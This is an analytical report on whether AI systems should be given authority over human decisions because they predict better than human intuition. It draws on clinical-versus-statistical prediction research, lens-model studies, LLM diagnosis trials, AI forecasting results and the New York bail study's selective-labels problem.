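# Should AI Systems Be Given Authority over Human Decisions Because They Outperform Human Intuition?

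## The argument and the terms it uses

Judges, doctors, lenders and employers now use computer systems to predict things such as whether a patient has a disease or a borrower will repay a loan. On many such tasks, the systems predict better than experienced people do. Some people conclude that humans should defer to these systems or let them decide. This reasoning is older than modern artificial intelligence (AI). Psychologists compared simple formulas with expert judgement in the 1950s, and writers who favour machine decisions still rely on their findings.

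At a bail hearing in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will await trial at home or in jail. Judges already consult predictive algorithms when making this decision and at sentencing, as Simmons describes in *Big Data, Machine Judges, and the Legitimacy of the Criminal Justice System*. Suppose a judge has a man's file and a risk score that puts his chance of missing his court date at 30 percent.

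That number is a prediction, an estimate of a fact that nobody in the courtroom knows. A decision is a choice among actions, and the judge can release the defendant, release him with conditions, or jail him. To choose, she also needs to know what each action would change. A text message the day before might bring a forgetful defendant to court but wouldn't stop one who means to run. Jail ensures that he attends, but he may lose his job. She then has to weigh these outcomes, which means deciding how many people who would have attended anyway she is willing to jail to prevent one missed hearing. Two judges can agree on the 30 percent and every other fact in the file and still rule differently, without either having predicted badly.

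*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a dispute in which people confused how bullets perform with what matters in a bullet. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their round-nosed bullets with hollow-point ones, which they expected to be better at stopping a person from firing back. The American Civil Liberties Union and others objected that the new bullets caused far worse injuries. Each side found ballistics experts and argued for its bullet. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, then asked the policymakers what mattered in a bullet (stopping power, serious injury, harm to bystanders) and had ballistics experts rate each bullet on those points only. The policymakers could not agree on how much each point should count, so Hammond and Adelman counted them equally. They found a bullet that stopped people better and injured them less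 than the one then in use, and the city council accepted it. Denver was lucky that such a bullet existed, but even there, ballistics could not determine how much each point should count.

Now suppose the judge's printout also includes a recommendation to detain the man. If she treats it as advice, she weighs it with everything else and may find it unpersuasive. She defers if she adopts the recommendation because it came from the system, rather than because the reasons for it convinced her. A judge who reads the file, finds three earlier missed hearings and concludes for herself that the man will run agrees with the system without deferring to it. Both judges sign the same order, so counting how often judges follow recommendations does not measure how often they defer.

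The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004, revised 2025) separates authorities whose judgements are reasons to believe something from authorities whose directives are reasons to do something. A doctor has the first kind, often called epistemic authority, because her diagnosis gives the patient reason to believe that he is ill. A legislature that sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour claims the second kind, practical authority, even over drivers who are sure that 65 would be safe. An accurate risk score might have epistemic authority for the judge, but the judge has practical authority over the defendant, who must go to jail if she orders it, whatever he thinks of her reasoning. Some philosophers, most notably Joseph Raz, add that a binding directive preempts a person's own reasons, meaning that it replaces them instead of being weighed along with them.

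People can also obey a power that has no right to their obedience. In the encyclopedia's terms, a power is a *de facto* authority if people generally obey it because they think it is entitled to rule. Legitimacy is the property that would make its rule rightful. Simmons asks whether the public will accept predictive algorithms in criminal justice as legitimate. That is a question about what people believe, and a survey cannot establish whether they would be right to accept the algorithms.

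### Two kinds of intuition

An intuition is a judgement that a person reaches quickly, usually from experience, without being able to state the steps. The word covers two different abilities. The first is expert intuition, such as a physician's hunch that a patient whose readings look stable is about to get worse. Most people lack this ability, which takes years to acquire and is limited to a specialty. The second is the everyday grasp of objects and people that almost everyone has from early childhood. A child uses intuitive physics to predict that a cup pushed past the edge of the table will fall. When she is a little older, she uses intuitive psychology to predict that a friend who did not see the keys move will look for them in the old place.

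A bail judge uses both expert intuition and common sense. She has learned from thousands of hearings to sense which defendants will flee, but she interprets a frightened man's silence using the ordinary understanding of people that any adult has. The classic comparisons between formulas and people concern expert intuition, so a formula that beats clinicians at diagnosis is no evidence about how well any machine understands everyday things like falling objects or frightened people.

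Even within expert judgement, the older research used "intuition" in a narrow sense. In the studies that Dawes reviewed, the expert and the formula worked from the same coded information, and the question was which combined it better. People chose that information, and Dawes thought they were good at choosing it but bad at combining it. He gave the example of chess grandmasters, who consider no more moves than lesser experts but know which ones to look at. So a formula that outperformed intuition at combining facts still depended on human intuition about which facts to collect. Systems that learn from raw text or images have since taken over part of that work, so the old result is a poor guide to how much or how little people still contribute.

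### How much to hand over

A court that buys a prediction system must decide what role the system will have. It may only inform, as when the judge reads the 30 percent estimate. It may recommend an outcome. It may set the default, so that the order reaches the judge already marked "detain" and she must act to change it, perhaps by writing out her reasons. With more authority, the system may decide subject to override, so that the order takes effect without the judge but she can change it. With the most authority, the system decides alone.

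One arrangement can involve two of these degrees at once. Dawes knew of four universities that used a formula to select applicants. All four used it as a first screen, then chose by human judgement among the applicants above a cut-off score. The formula alone rejected everyone below the cut-off, although the admissions staff could truthfully say that they made the final selection.

An AI system's influence can exceed its formal authority in less visible ways. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), the technology executive Tony Bader describes a recruiter who reviews an AI-generated shortlist and a procurement director who sees a ranked list of suppliers. Each approves the final choice, but by then the system has ranked the options, filtered the evidence and set the default. Bader writes that a signature shows who was accountable but leaves open who shaped the decision.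 He says the habit sets in because the recommendation is clear, the deadline is close, and challenging it takes extra work. His piece is an argument rather than a study and does not measure the size of the effect, but the mechanism is plausible. If software sorts the morning's bail files by risk and summarises each one, the judge already has a partly formed opinion when opening the top file, even if the system's official role is only to inform.

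Bader's claim bears on proposals that leave the final decision to a human. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, discusses the thresholds at which AI developers should run comprehensive risk evaluations. He suggests that an AI could do much of the technical work and propose the threshold, but that an accountable human might still need to accept or reject it. If Bader is right, the value of that human decision depends on whether the person sees any alternative to the proposed threshold and has enough evidence to prefer it.

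### The five premises

The case for giving machines authority because they outperform human intuition, which this report calls the outperformance argument, has five premises. Each is listed below, followed by what a defender would have to show.

1. *Machines predict more accurately than human intuition.* On the same cases, the machine's estimates must come closer than people's do to what later happened.
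2. *The advantage holds in the cases where people actually make decisions.* The machine's lead must survive the move from a test set to the courtroom or ward, where some outcomes go unrecorded and the human may know things that the data do not contain.
3. *Whoever predicts better decides better.* The extra accuracy must lead to better choices once the effects of each action and the weighing of outcomes come in.
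4. *People should defer to whatever decides better than they do.* A person must do better by adopting the machine's verdict than by weighing it with her own reasons, and must be able to tell that she is in that position.
5. *People should give authority to whatever they should defer to.* A good reason to follow a verdict must also be a ground for a right to bind people, including those who disagree with it.

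The conclusion depends on all of these claims. This is easy to miss because "outperform" can mean either making better forecasts or making better decisions. Someone may accept that a system is better than judges at predicting which defendants will flee, but deny that it makes better decisions, because she thinks courts jail too many people however accurate the predictions are. Someone else may think that a judge should follow the system nearly every time, but that the power to jail people should stay with a person who is accountable for using it.

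Giving a system less authority is much easier to justify. A system that only informs the judge can improve her rulings even if it predicts somewhat worse than she does overall, provided that it errs on different cases and she can make use of the difference. The argument therefore mainly has to justify the step from consulting a machine to obeying it.

### Who has argued for it

The five-step argument is a reconstruction. The writers people cite in support of it each accept some of its steps, but they stop at different points.

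Paul Meehl, the psychologist whose 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* began the research, was concerned with the first premise. According to *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of his work, he considered it central to applied psychology whether clinicians or statistical rules combine psychological data into better predictions. He concluded early that the literature strongly favoured the rules, which is a claim about method. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) later brought the comparison closer to the courts. It opens with parole in Pennsylvania, where a board considers certain offenders for release once they have served half of their maximum sentence.

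Dawes went further and made a moral argument. He thought it ethically superior to use formulas in socially important decisions, and he called it unethical conceit to trust a half-hour interview over years of grades and a carefully designed test. If treating people as well as possible means adding up a few numbers, he wrote, "so be it." His argument includes the third premise and a version of the fourth addressed to professionals, in which an admissions committee owes its applicants the more accurate method. The committee's duty does not oblige a rejected applicant to accept that the formula has a right to reject her. Dawes did not suggest that it had such a right, and he insisted that people choose what goes into the formula.

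Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, in *Noise* (2021), gave the case a new emphasis on noise, which they define as unwanted variation in judgements of the same problem, as when two judges would sentence the same offender to very different terms. A fixed algorithm gives the same answer to the same file, and bail is one of their examples. Much of the book, though, recommends better procedures for human judges, with algorithms as one option among several. They also warn that rules can discard information that an individual judge has. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang provide some support for that worry in bail decisions, with suggestive evidence that high-performing judges are more likely than low-performing ones to use relevant information that the algorithm lacks. A law review notice, *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, criticises the book for treating algorithms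 in less depth than its other subjects.

Speaking for himself, Kahneman was much blunter. "You should replace humans by algorithms whenever possible," he told a conference in 2017, in remarks printed as Kahneman (2019), *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"*. Another participant had suggested that evaluating outcomes would remain a human task, but Kahneman saw no reason why it should. He drew on a finding that a simple equation built to predict a clinician's judgements predicts the real outcomes better than the clinician does, because the equation is free of the clinician's noise. He argued that, in the same way, a program that observed a person's choices would make better choices for her than she makes herself.

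The extension is less certain than the finding. A clinician's predictions can be checked against what happened to the patients, but there is no such record for checking a person's choices among outcomes, and some of the variation in those choices may reflect a change of mind. Kahneman was also talking about who should do a job, which doesn't settle who may make binding decisions for others. By 2021 he was predicting that AI would clearly win against human intelligence, and he called some of the scenarios for human leadership "rather frightening" (Adams, 2021, *Daniel Kahneman*).

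Sunstein's own position is conditional. In *Algorithms, Correcting Biases*, Sunstein (2019) argues that an algorithm predicts flight risk much better than bail judges do, largely because the judges give too much weight to the current offence. In *Governing by Algorithm?*, Sunstein (2022) finds properly constructed algorithms very promising for government agencies, but grants that algorithms can also encode or perpetuate discrimination. In Thought Economics' *We have a lot of phobias around algorithms*, he acknowledges that they sometimes will not outperform people. Where lives are at stake and an algorithm reduces both noise and bias, he finds the moral case for using it "really strong." That is close to the fourth premise, but only for cases in which someone has already established the earlier ones.

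The historian Yuval Noah Harari uses the word "authority" more freely than any of these writers, and mostly descriptively. In *Week Three*, Chace quotes a passage from Harari's *Homo Deus* that says new technologies may reverse the humanist revolution, "stripping humans of their authority" in favour of algorithms. Harari uses "humanism" to mean the view that a person's own feelings and free choices are the highest authority. He expects machines to undermine this view by knowing people better than they know themselves. In Nautilus' *Yuval Noah Harari Is Worried About Our Souls*, he imagines a system that monitors a person's moods and emotions more closely than she or her therapist ever could.

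Harari uses "authority" in these passages in the *de facto* sense. He predicts whom people will obey and leaves the justification to others. In a Financial Times essay excerpted in Seenthis' *#Dataism*, he credits "high-tech gurus and Silicon Valley prophets" with the story that legitimises the authority of algorithms. In Noema's *Human History ‘Will End When Men Become Gods’*, he himself says the shift brings some very good things and some big dangers, and he describes a company that rejects an applicant on an algorithm's recommendation and cannot tell him why. In Luckbox's *A Future Without Free Will*, his example is Google, which billions of people trust to find reliable information. He writes that as people come to rely on it, they become less able to search for themselves.

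## Where machines predict better than people, and why

For his 1954 book, Meehl gathered roughly 20 studies in which trained people and a statistical rule had predicted the same outcomes. In one example that Dawes recounts, the task was to predict how professors would rate students who had just finished a doctorate, using the students' test scores, grades and letters of recommendation. In nearly every study, the rule did at least as well as the people. By 1965 Meehl could name only one study in which clinicians had predicted better, and the psychologist Lewis Goldberg later disputed that one. Dawes searched the literature again in 1979 and found no study in which clinicians beat a rule that used the same coded information.

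Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) made a much larger count in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, covering 136 studies from medicine and psychology. They classed a prediction as mechanical if it came from a fixed procedure that always gives the same answer for the same data. On average, the mechanical predictions were about 10 percent more accurate. Depending on the analysis, they were substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, while the clinicians were substantially better in 6 to 16 percent. Experienced clinicians did no better against the formulas than inexperienced ones, and clinicians did relatively worse when the data included an interview.

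About half of the studies ended close to a tie. Those results don't support the claim that machines predict better, though a hospital might still choose the formula because it costs less than an hour of a clinician's time. Clinicians clearly won a few studies. Grove and Meehl argued in a 1996 paper that some of these wins were flukes and that in others the clinicians had more information than the formula.

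### How crude a winning formula can be

The rules in Meehl's review used weights fitted to past cases, so predictors that had proved more useful counted for more. Dawes found that formulas without fitted weights still beat experts. At the University of Oregon, he compared several ways of predicting how professors would rate graduate students some years after admission. He scored each method by its correlation with the later ratings, where 0 means the predictions are no help and 1 means they track the ratings perfectly.

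The admissions committee's ratings scored 0.19. Dawes compared them with a formula that combined test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college. The formula scored 0.38 when he fitted the weights on one half of the students and tested them on the other. It scored 0.48 when he put the three predictors on a common scale and weighted them equally. The committee's figure comes from only 23 of the 111 students, because the rating scale changed slightly from year to year, so this comparison would be weak evidence on its own.

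Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan had found the same pattern in other studies. They also tried formulas that copied the judges, with weights fitted to the judges' predictions instead of to what later happened. Finally, they generated 10,000 formulas per study with random weights, deciding in advance only whether each predictor should count for or against. The table gives the average correlation with the real outcome.

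| Outcome | Judges | Formula copying the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, from a personality test | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| First-year grades, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
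| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The judges came last in every row. Fitted weights did best on the psychiatric diagnoses, with 861 patients, while equal weights did best on the students, with only about 100 in each study. Weights fitted to a small sample reflect chance patterns in that sample, and Dawes thought fitting was worthwhile only with at least 15 or 20 cases per predictor. Getting the weights somewhat wrong also reduces accuracy only slightly. If X and Y are two unrelated predictors, the scores X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate at 0.80, even though they give the greater weight to different predictors.

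Most of these predictions are poor in absolute terms. A dean told Dawes that a formula with a correlation of 0.4 was hardly worth having, even if the committee managed only 0.2, because "twice nothing is nothing." Dawes replied that 0.4 accounts for 16 percent of the variation in outcomes and 0.2 for only 4 percent, and he asked why anyone assumed that the rest was predictable. His reply is a good reason to prefer the formula to the committee, but it also concedes that neither could predict most of what separates successful students from unsuccessful ones.

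### What judges lose and what they can add

A trained judge who predicts less accurately than a formula with random weights must have some problem besides weighing the evidence wrongly. The lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed to study perception, separates the possible problems. In *Brunswik's Lens Model*, Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025) compare the pieces of information a judge has, which they call cues, to a lens through which she views something she can't observe directly.

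Take a physician who estimates how ill each of her patients will be tomorrow, using today's temperature, pulse and blood results as cues. An analyst can fit two formulas to the same cues. One predicts how ill the patients turned out to be, and the other predicts what the physician said. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give the equation that connects the two:

accuracy = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

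Accuracy is the correlation between the physician's estimates and the real outcomes. The other four symbols are also correlations.

- Re is the correlation between the outcome formula's predictions and the real outcomes. It measures how predictable the illness is from these cues.
- Rs is the correlation between the second formula's predictions and the physician's actual estimates. It equals 1 if she applies the same weights to every patient without wavering.
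- G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It measures how closely her weighting of the cues matches the correct one.
- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive if, when she departs from her usual weights, the patient tends to differ from the outcome formula's prediction in the same direction.

The square roots measure how much each formula leaves unexplained. If either formula fits perfectly, its square root is zero and C has no effect.

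Suppose that G is 0.9, Re is 0.7 and Rs is 0.75. The physician weighs the cues almost correctly but applies her weights inconsistently. If C is 0, her departures from those weights are pure noise, and her accuracy is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.75, or 0.47. A formula that copies her uses her weights every time, so Rs rises to 1 and accuracy rises to 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63. The best formula also has the correct weights, so G rises to 1 and accuracy reaches 0.70. Of the 0.23 difference in accuracy between the physician and the best formula, 0.16 comes from her inconsistency and 0.07 from her slightly wrong weights.

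Now suppose that she also examines the patients and notices a grey complexion or laboured breathing that nobody records in the file. If this makes C equal to 0.5, the second half of the equation adds 0.5 × 0.71 × 0.66, or about 0.24. Her accuracy is then 0.71, slightly higher than that of the best formula that uses only the recorded cues. Her consistency, Rs, is the same as before, because it is calculated from the file alone, and judgments based on bedside observations lower it just as lapses of attention do. Forcing her to stick to her own weights would raise her accuracy from 0.47 to 0.63 in the first case but lower it from 0.71 to 0.63 in the second.

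Human judgments contain a lot of noise. Kaufmann and colleagues note that different people often judge identical cues differently, as does the same person seeing a case again. They describe a 1955 study by Kenneth Hammond in which ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four features of their responses to inkblots. The psychologists' median accuracy was 0.47.

Judging by Karelaia and Hogarth's averages, few people come close to having enough outside knowledge to make up for this. Their review covered 259 judgement tasks in 78 papers (the published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), counts 249). People's accuracy averaged 0.55, against an estimated 0.64 for formulas that copied them. C, the measure of outside knowledge, averaged only 0.05, while the physician in the example would need about 0.48 to match the best formula.

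The design of the studies probably accounts for part of that result. C averaged 0.03 when researchers gave people the cues and 0.13 when people had to find or assess the cues themselves. Karelaia and Hogarth take the difference as a sign that the judges were using information the researchers had left out of their formulas. A judge who receives a typed list of numbers has little chance to use information that the formula lacks. The averages are also rough. According to *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, earlier reviews of this kind did not properly correct for measurement error, which may have biased their estimates.

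People can also notice the relevant evidence and still fail to use it. In a 1972 study that Dawes describes, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw, and rated the overall severity of each patient's disease. The ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival.

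Dawes knew of only one published exception to the success of formulas that copy judges. In that study, 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers classified 74 percent of the firms correctly on average, and the formulas copying them 72 percent. Goldberg then rescaled the financial ratios, some of which had very lopsided distributions, and found that 72 percent of the formulas now beat the officers they copied. Dawes also noted that one ratio, assets to liabilities, classified 80 percent of the firms correctly on its own.

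### When experience makes intuition trustworthy

None of this proves that expert intuition is always bad. The psychologist Gary Klein had spent years studying people whose intuitions work, such as fire commanders who sense that a building is about to collapse. Kahneman had learned from Meehl's tradition to distrust expert intuition. They wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) to find out where they disagreed, and ended up agreeing on two conditions under which an expert's intuition deserves trust.

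For a person's intuition to be reliable, the environment must be regular enough that the cues she observes have a stable relation to what happens next. She must also have had the chance to learn those regularities through long practice with prompt and clear feedback. A neonatal nurse who senses an infection in a baby before the blood test confirms it meets both conditions, because infections produce signs and she learns within a day or so whether she was right. An environment can be regular even when outcomes are uncertain. A poker player can't know the next card, but the odds are stable and he sees thousands of hands. Kahneman and Klein give long-range political forecasting and picking individual shares as contrasting examples, because experts in those fields have few stable cues to learn from.

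Kahneman and Klein warn against using an expert's confidence as a test of her judgment, because she can feel equally sure in either kind of environment. The same person may also meet the conditions for one task but not for another. A psychotherapist sees within seconds how a patient reacts to a remark, but she may never learn how he is doing five years later.

Feedback can also mislead. Dawes gives the example of a waiter who decides that the people at a table are poor tippers, serves them less attentively and gets a small tip. He takes the tip as confirmation, so he may never learn to doubt his intuition. A bail judge has a similar difficulty, since she never finds out whether a defendant she jailed would have come to court.

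Kahneman and Klein's conditions also help explain when machines have the advantage. They thought algorithms beat people most clearly where the cues are weak, because people miss faint regularities or apply them unevenly. They thought machines also do better where outcomes are almost perfectly predictable, because people's attention occasionally lapses. The lens studies fit this account only loosely. Karelaia and Hogarth found that people weighed cues about as well, and as consistently, in unpredictable tasks as in predictable ones. But their participants made 88 judgements each on average, which is far less practice than the years Kahneman and Klein had in mind.

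### A language model against physicians

A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text, can work directly from the notes in a medical record, which the formulas in the older research could not do. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 series of models with physicians in six experiments.

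Five of the experiments used written cases:

- On 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the model's list of possible diagnoses included the correct one 78 percent of the time. On a subset of 101 cases with a human comparison, it beat the physicians.
- On 20 teaching cases, two doctors graded how well the model set out its reasoning. It received a perfect score on 78 of 80 responses, against 28 of 80 for senior physicians. It was not significantly better at listing the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss.
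- On five cases about how to treat a patient, the model's median score was 89 percent. Physicians with their usual reference sources scored 34 percent.
- On six diagnostic cases that had never been public, the model's median was 97 percent and the physicians' was 74, but with so few cases the difference fell just short of statistical significance.
- On five cases that asked for the probability of a disease before and after a test, the model did about as well as GPT-4, an older model. The 553 clinicians' estimates varied much more widely than either model's.

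The clinicians' scattered probabilities are noise of the sort the lens model describes, since all of them had read the same case.

The sixth experiment is the most realistic. The researchers gave the model and two senior physicians the records of 76 emergency patients at a Boston hospital and asked for a diagnosis at three points in each patient's stay. Two other physicians graded the answers without knowing which came from the model, and they could almost never tell. At triage, when a patient has just arrived and little is known, the model gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one for 51 patients (67.1 percent), compared with 42 (55.3 percent) and 38 (50.0 percent) for the two physicians. By the time the hospital admitted the patients, the model's lead over the better physician had shrunk from nine patients to two, and the differences were no longer significant.

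The experiment is good evidence that the model was better at this task, though two physicians are a small sample of the profession and the graders gave the same score only 54 percent of the time. It was also retrospective, using patients the hospital had already treated, such as the lupus patient mentioned in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and point out that emergency doctors often have to decide who needs care first and where to send them, which is a different task from diagnosis.

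The physicians, like the model, worked from text alone, so they could not hear how distressed a patient sounded or look at a scan. In lens model terms, this kept C low for the physicians by withholding observations that might let them outperform a system that has only the file. The comparison therefore has the same limit as the ones Dawes reviewed.

The model's age, however, means the results may understate what newer models can do. According to the preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI released the version used for the emergency cases in December 2024, almost 17 months before *Science* published the results. Brodeur and colleagues expect newer models to do as well or better, which seems likely, although the o1 models did not clearly improve on GPT-4 in every experiment. They dropped "superhuman"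 from the title before publication. The results in *Science* support the milder claim that the model outperformed most of the physicians it was compared with on most of the tasks.

### Forecasting world events

A model may have seen the answers to written cases in training, but it can't have seen the answers in a forecasting competition, because nobody knows them when forecasters submit their predictions. The human competitors are also stronger than the average professional. The best, known as superforecasters, have long records of accurate predictions. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead.

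In February, Metaculus (2026), which runs a public forecasting platform, reported that its professional forecasters still beat the AI systems. It projected that AI would overtake its wider community of forecasters by April 2026 and the professionals by mid-2027. On September 5, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times reports that AI systems also finished second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, with people third and fourth.

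A tournament is an imperfect test of who forecasts better. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting firm Preseen, compares these results to exhibition matches. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a stricter, continuing test called ForecastBench. In July it announced that AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters, meaning that their results were statistically indistinguishable. The forecasting evidence therefore suggests that the best machines are tied with the best people, or perhaps slightly ahead. The machines' advantage over most people should be larger, since most people forecast much worse than superforecasters do.

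Some of the other evidence is weaker than it looks. Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. A return that large depends on bet size and luck as well as forecasting skill, and reporters tend to write about the most successful traders. The people making the boldest claims often sell forecasts. Dan Schwarz, cofounder of the forecasting company FutureSearch, says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that by 2030 today's decision-making will seem like "complete Stone Age thinking."

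The forecaster at Telling the Future doubted a year earlier that AI could compete. He still thinks language models have worse general judgement than people, because they lack the feel for events that comes from living. But he now thinks forecasting needs less of that judgement than he had supposed, because people fall back on it when proper research would take too long, and an AI system can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question in the Metaculus Cup, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the website of Ethiopia's election board. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. The system can also check nearly every part of a forecast against how often similar things have happened before.

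This advantage differs from the consistency of Dawes's formulas, which depended on people to choose the cues. The forecasting systems find cues that no human forecaster would have time to look for, which makes it harder for a person to predict better than they do by using outside knowledge. They still make mistakes that Dawes's formulas could not. Telling the Future reports that they sometimes misapply the rules of probability, give too much weight to their own reasoning and miss connections that other forecasters find.

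AI systems also have a weaker record on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if we do something. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* contrasts asking whether a party will win an election with asking how its victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. About a year before that essay, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts consulted for the essay expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the top superforecasters, but would not guess how they compared with an average intelligent person.

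## What a comparison with human judges can miss

When a bail judge jails a defendant, nobody finds out whether he would have come back for his hearing. Bail decisions therefore can't all be scored the way predictions in a forecasting tournament can, where each event happens or doesn't, whatever anyone predicted. The missing outcomes matter for the second premise of the outperformance argument, that the machine's advantage survives outside the test set.

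### The New York bail study

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) estimated how New York City's bail decisions would have turned out if an algorithm had chosen whom to release. It used records of about 750,000 people who were arrested between 2008 and 2013 and whose release was up to a judge. New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so the main outcome was a missed court date, which the paper calls "crime" for short.

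The researchers trained the algorithm on released defendants, using facts from the file such as age, the current charge and earlier convictions. It built many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before. The researchers then used it to rank defendants whose records they had held back from training by predicted risk, and simulated a policy that released people in that order, starting with those at lowest risk.

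Compared with the judges' decisions, the simulated policy could reduce crime by up to 24.7 percent while jailing the same number of people, or reduce the number of people in jail by up to 41.9 percent with no increase in crime. Kleinberg and colleagues also found that every category of crime, including violent crime, could fall while racial disparities shrank.

*Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms*, the text of a 2023 lecture by Sunstein on the Blog of the APA, describes where the judges went wrong. They released 48.5 percent of the defendants the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1 percent. Of those released, 56.3 percent failed to return to court, and the police rearrested 62.7 percent. This part of the evidence is solid because these defendants were free and the authorities recorded what they did. The headline estimates are less certain because they also depend on defendants who were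 in jail.

### The missing outcomes

If a court jails more of the riskiest defendants, it has to release an equal number whom the judges had jailed to keep its jailing rate constant. Suppose the algorithm would jail 100 defendants whom the judges released and release 100 whom they jailed. Of the 100 whom the judges released, 35 went on to offend. The algorithm estimates that 10 percent of the other 100 would offend if released, so the court expects 25 fewer offences.

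The 35 offences were counted, but the 10 were estimated from people with similar files whom the judges released. The judges may have treated the two groups differently for a reason that wasn't in the files. Perhaps they could tell which young men belonged to gangs and released only the others. The released men would then be less likely to offend than jailed men with identical files. If the true rate among the 100 jailed defendants is 40 percent, releasing them leads to 40 offences, 5 more than before. Testing the algorithm on released defendants might not reveal this increase.

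However, the swap prevents offences as long as these defendants' true rate is below 35 percent, which it would be even if the algorithm understated their risk by a factor of three.

In machine learning, a label is the outcome recorded for a past case. The selective labels problem arises when people's earlier decisions determine which cases get a label. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), which set out the problem formally, uses bail as an example. The problem also occurs in medicine, where doctors learn the results only for the patients they choose to test. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), researchers rarely have a representative sample of the people for whom they want to evaluate a prediction.

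*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes the missing outcomes of people whom human judges rejected as an overlooked challenge in research that finds machines better than people. In Dawes's Oregon data, for example, the professors could rate only the students the admissions committee had accepted, so nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done. If the committee was good at spotting hopeless applicants, its greatest successes are missing from the comparison. The same gap affects the formula's score, but probably less, because the committee did the selecting.

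How much the missing outcomes matter depends on what influences judges besides the file. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, distinguishes private information, such as a gang tattoo, from noise, such as the effects of tiredness. Some of what judges respond to looks like noise. In his lecture, Sunstein describes research by Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, who found that a defendant's mugshot helps predict whether the judge will jail him, even after controlling for race, skin colour and demographics. Judges were more likely to release people who looked clean and tidy, and people with wider or puffier faces. A judge who jails a man for looking dishevelled has used something outside the file, but the man is probably not much more dangerous than the file suggests.

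### Checking the algorithm against lenient judges

Kleinberg and colleagues used the differences between judges to rely less on guesses about what jailed defendants would have done if released. The court assigned cases roughly at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. Lenient judges released some people whom strict judges would have jailed, and the court then learned what those people did.

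Suppose two judges each have 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge releases 900 people, of whom 180 offend. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 150 offend. Researchers can use the algorithm to pick the 100 riskiest people among the lenient judge's 900 and work out what would have happened if she had jailed them too. If 45 of those 100 offended, then 135 of the remaining 800 did. The algorithm would have jailed as many people as the strict judge, and 15 fewer of those released would have offended. Researchers don't have to guess what a jailed person would have done, because all 900 were released. *The Selective Labels Problem* calls this method contraction, since it shrinks the group that the lenient judge released.

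New York's strictest judges did badly in comparisons of this kind. According to Sunstein's lecture, they could have jailed the same number of people and achieved a 75.8 percent larger reduction in crime, or achieved the same reduction while jailing only 48.2 percent as many people.

But contraction tests the algorithm only in combination with a lenient judge. The judge in the example had already jailed 100 people, perhaps including gang members whose files looked harmless. The algorithm only had to choose whom else to jail from the people she released. The result is therefore good evidence for adding the algorithm's picks to a lenient judge's, but weaker evidence for replacing her with it.

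The comparison also cannot show what would happen if a court released people whom even lenient judges jail. This limits the claim about cutting the jail population more than the claim about cutting crime. A court that wanted 41.9 percent fewer people in jail would have to release many defendants, and for some of them there may be no records from lenient judges to confirm the estimate. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* points out that some defendants are not eligible for bail, so their chance of release is zero.

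That paper's proposed remedy is to learn from cases in which human experts consistently agree. If nearly every judge jails a certain kind of defendant, developers can treat the agreement as evidence that such defendants are dangerous. This makes sense if the judges agree because of their expertise, but they may agree because they share a mistake. Sunstein attributes the New York results to judges in general giving too much weight to the current charge, and that error would produce this kind of agreement.

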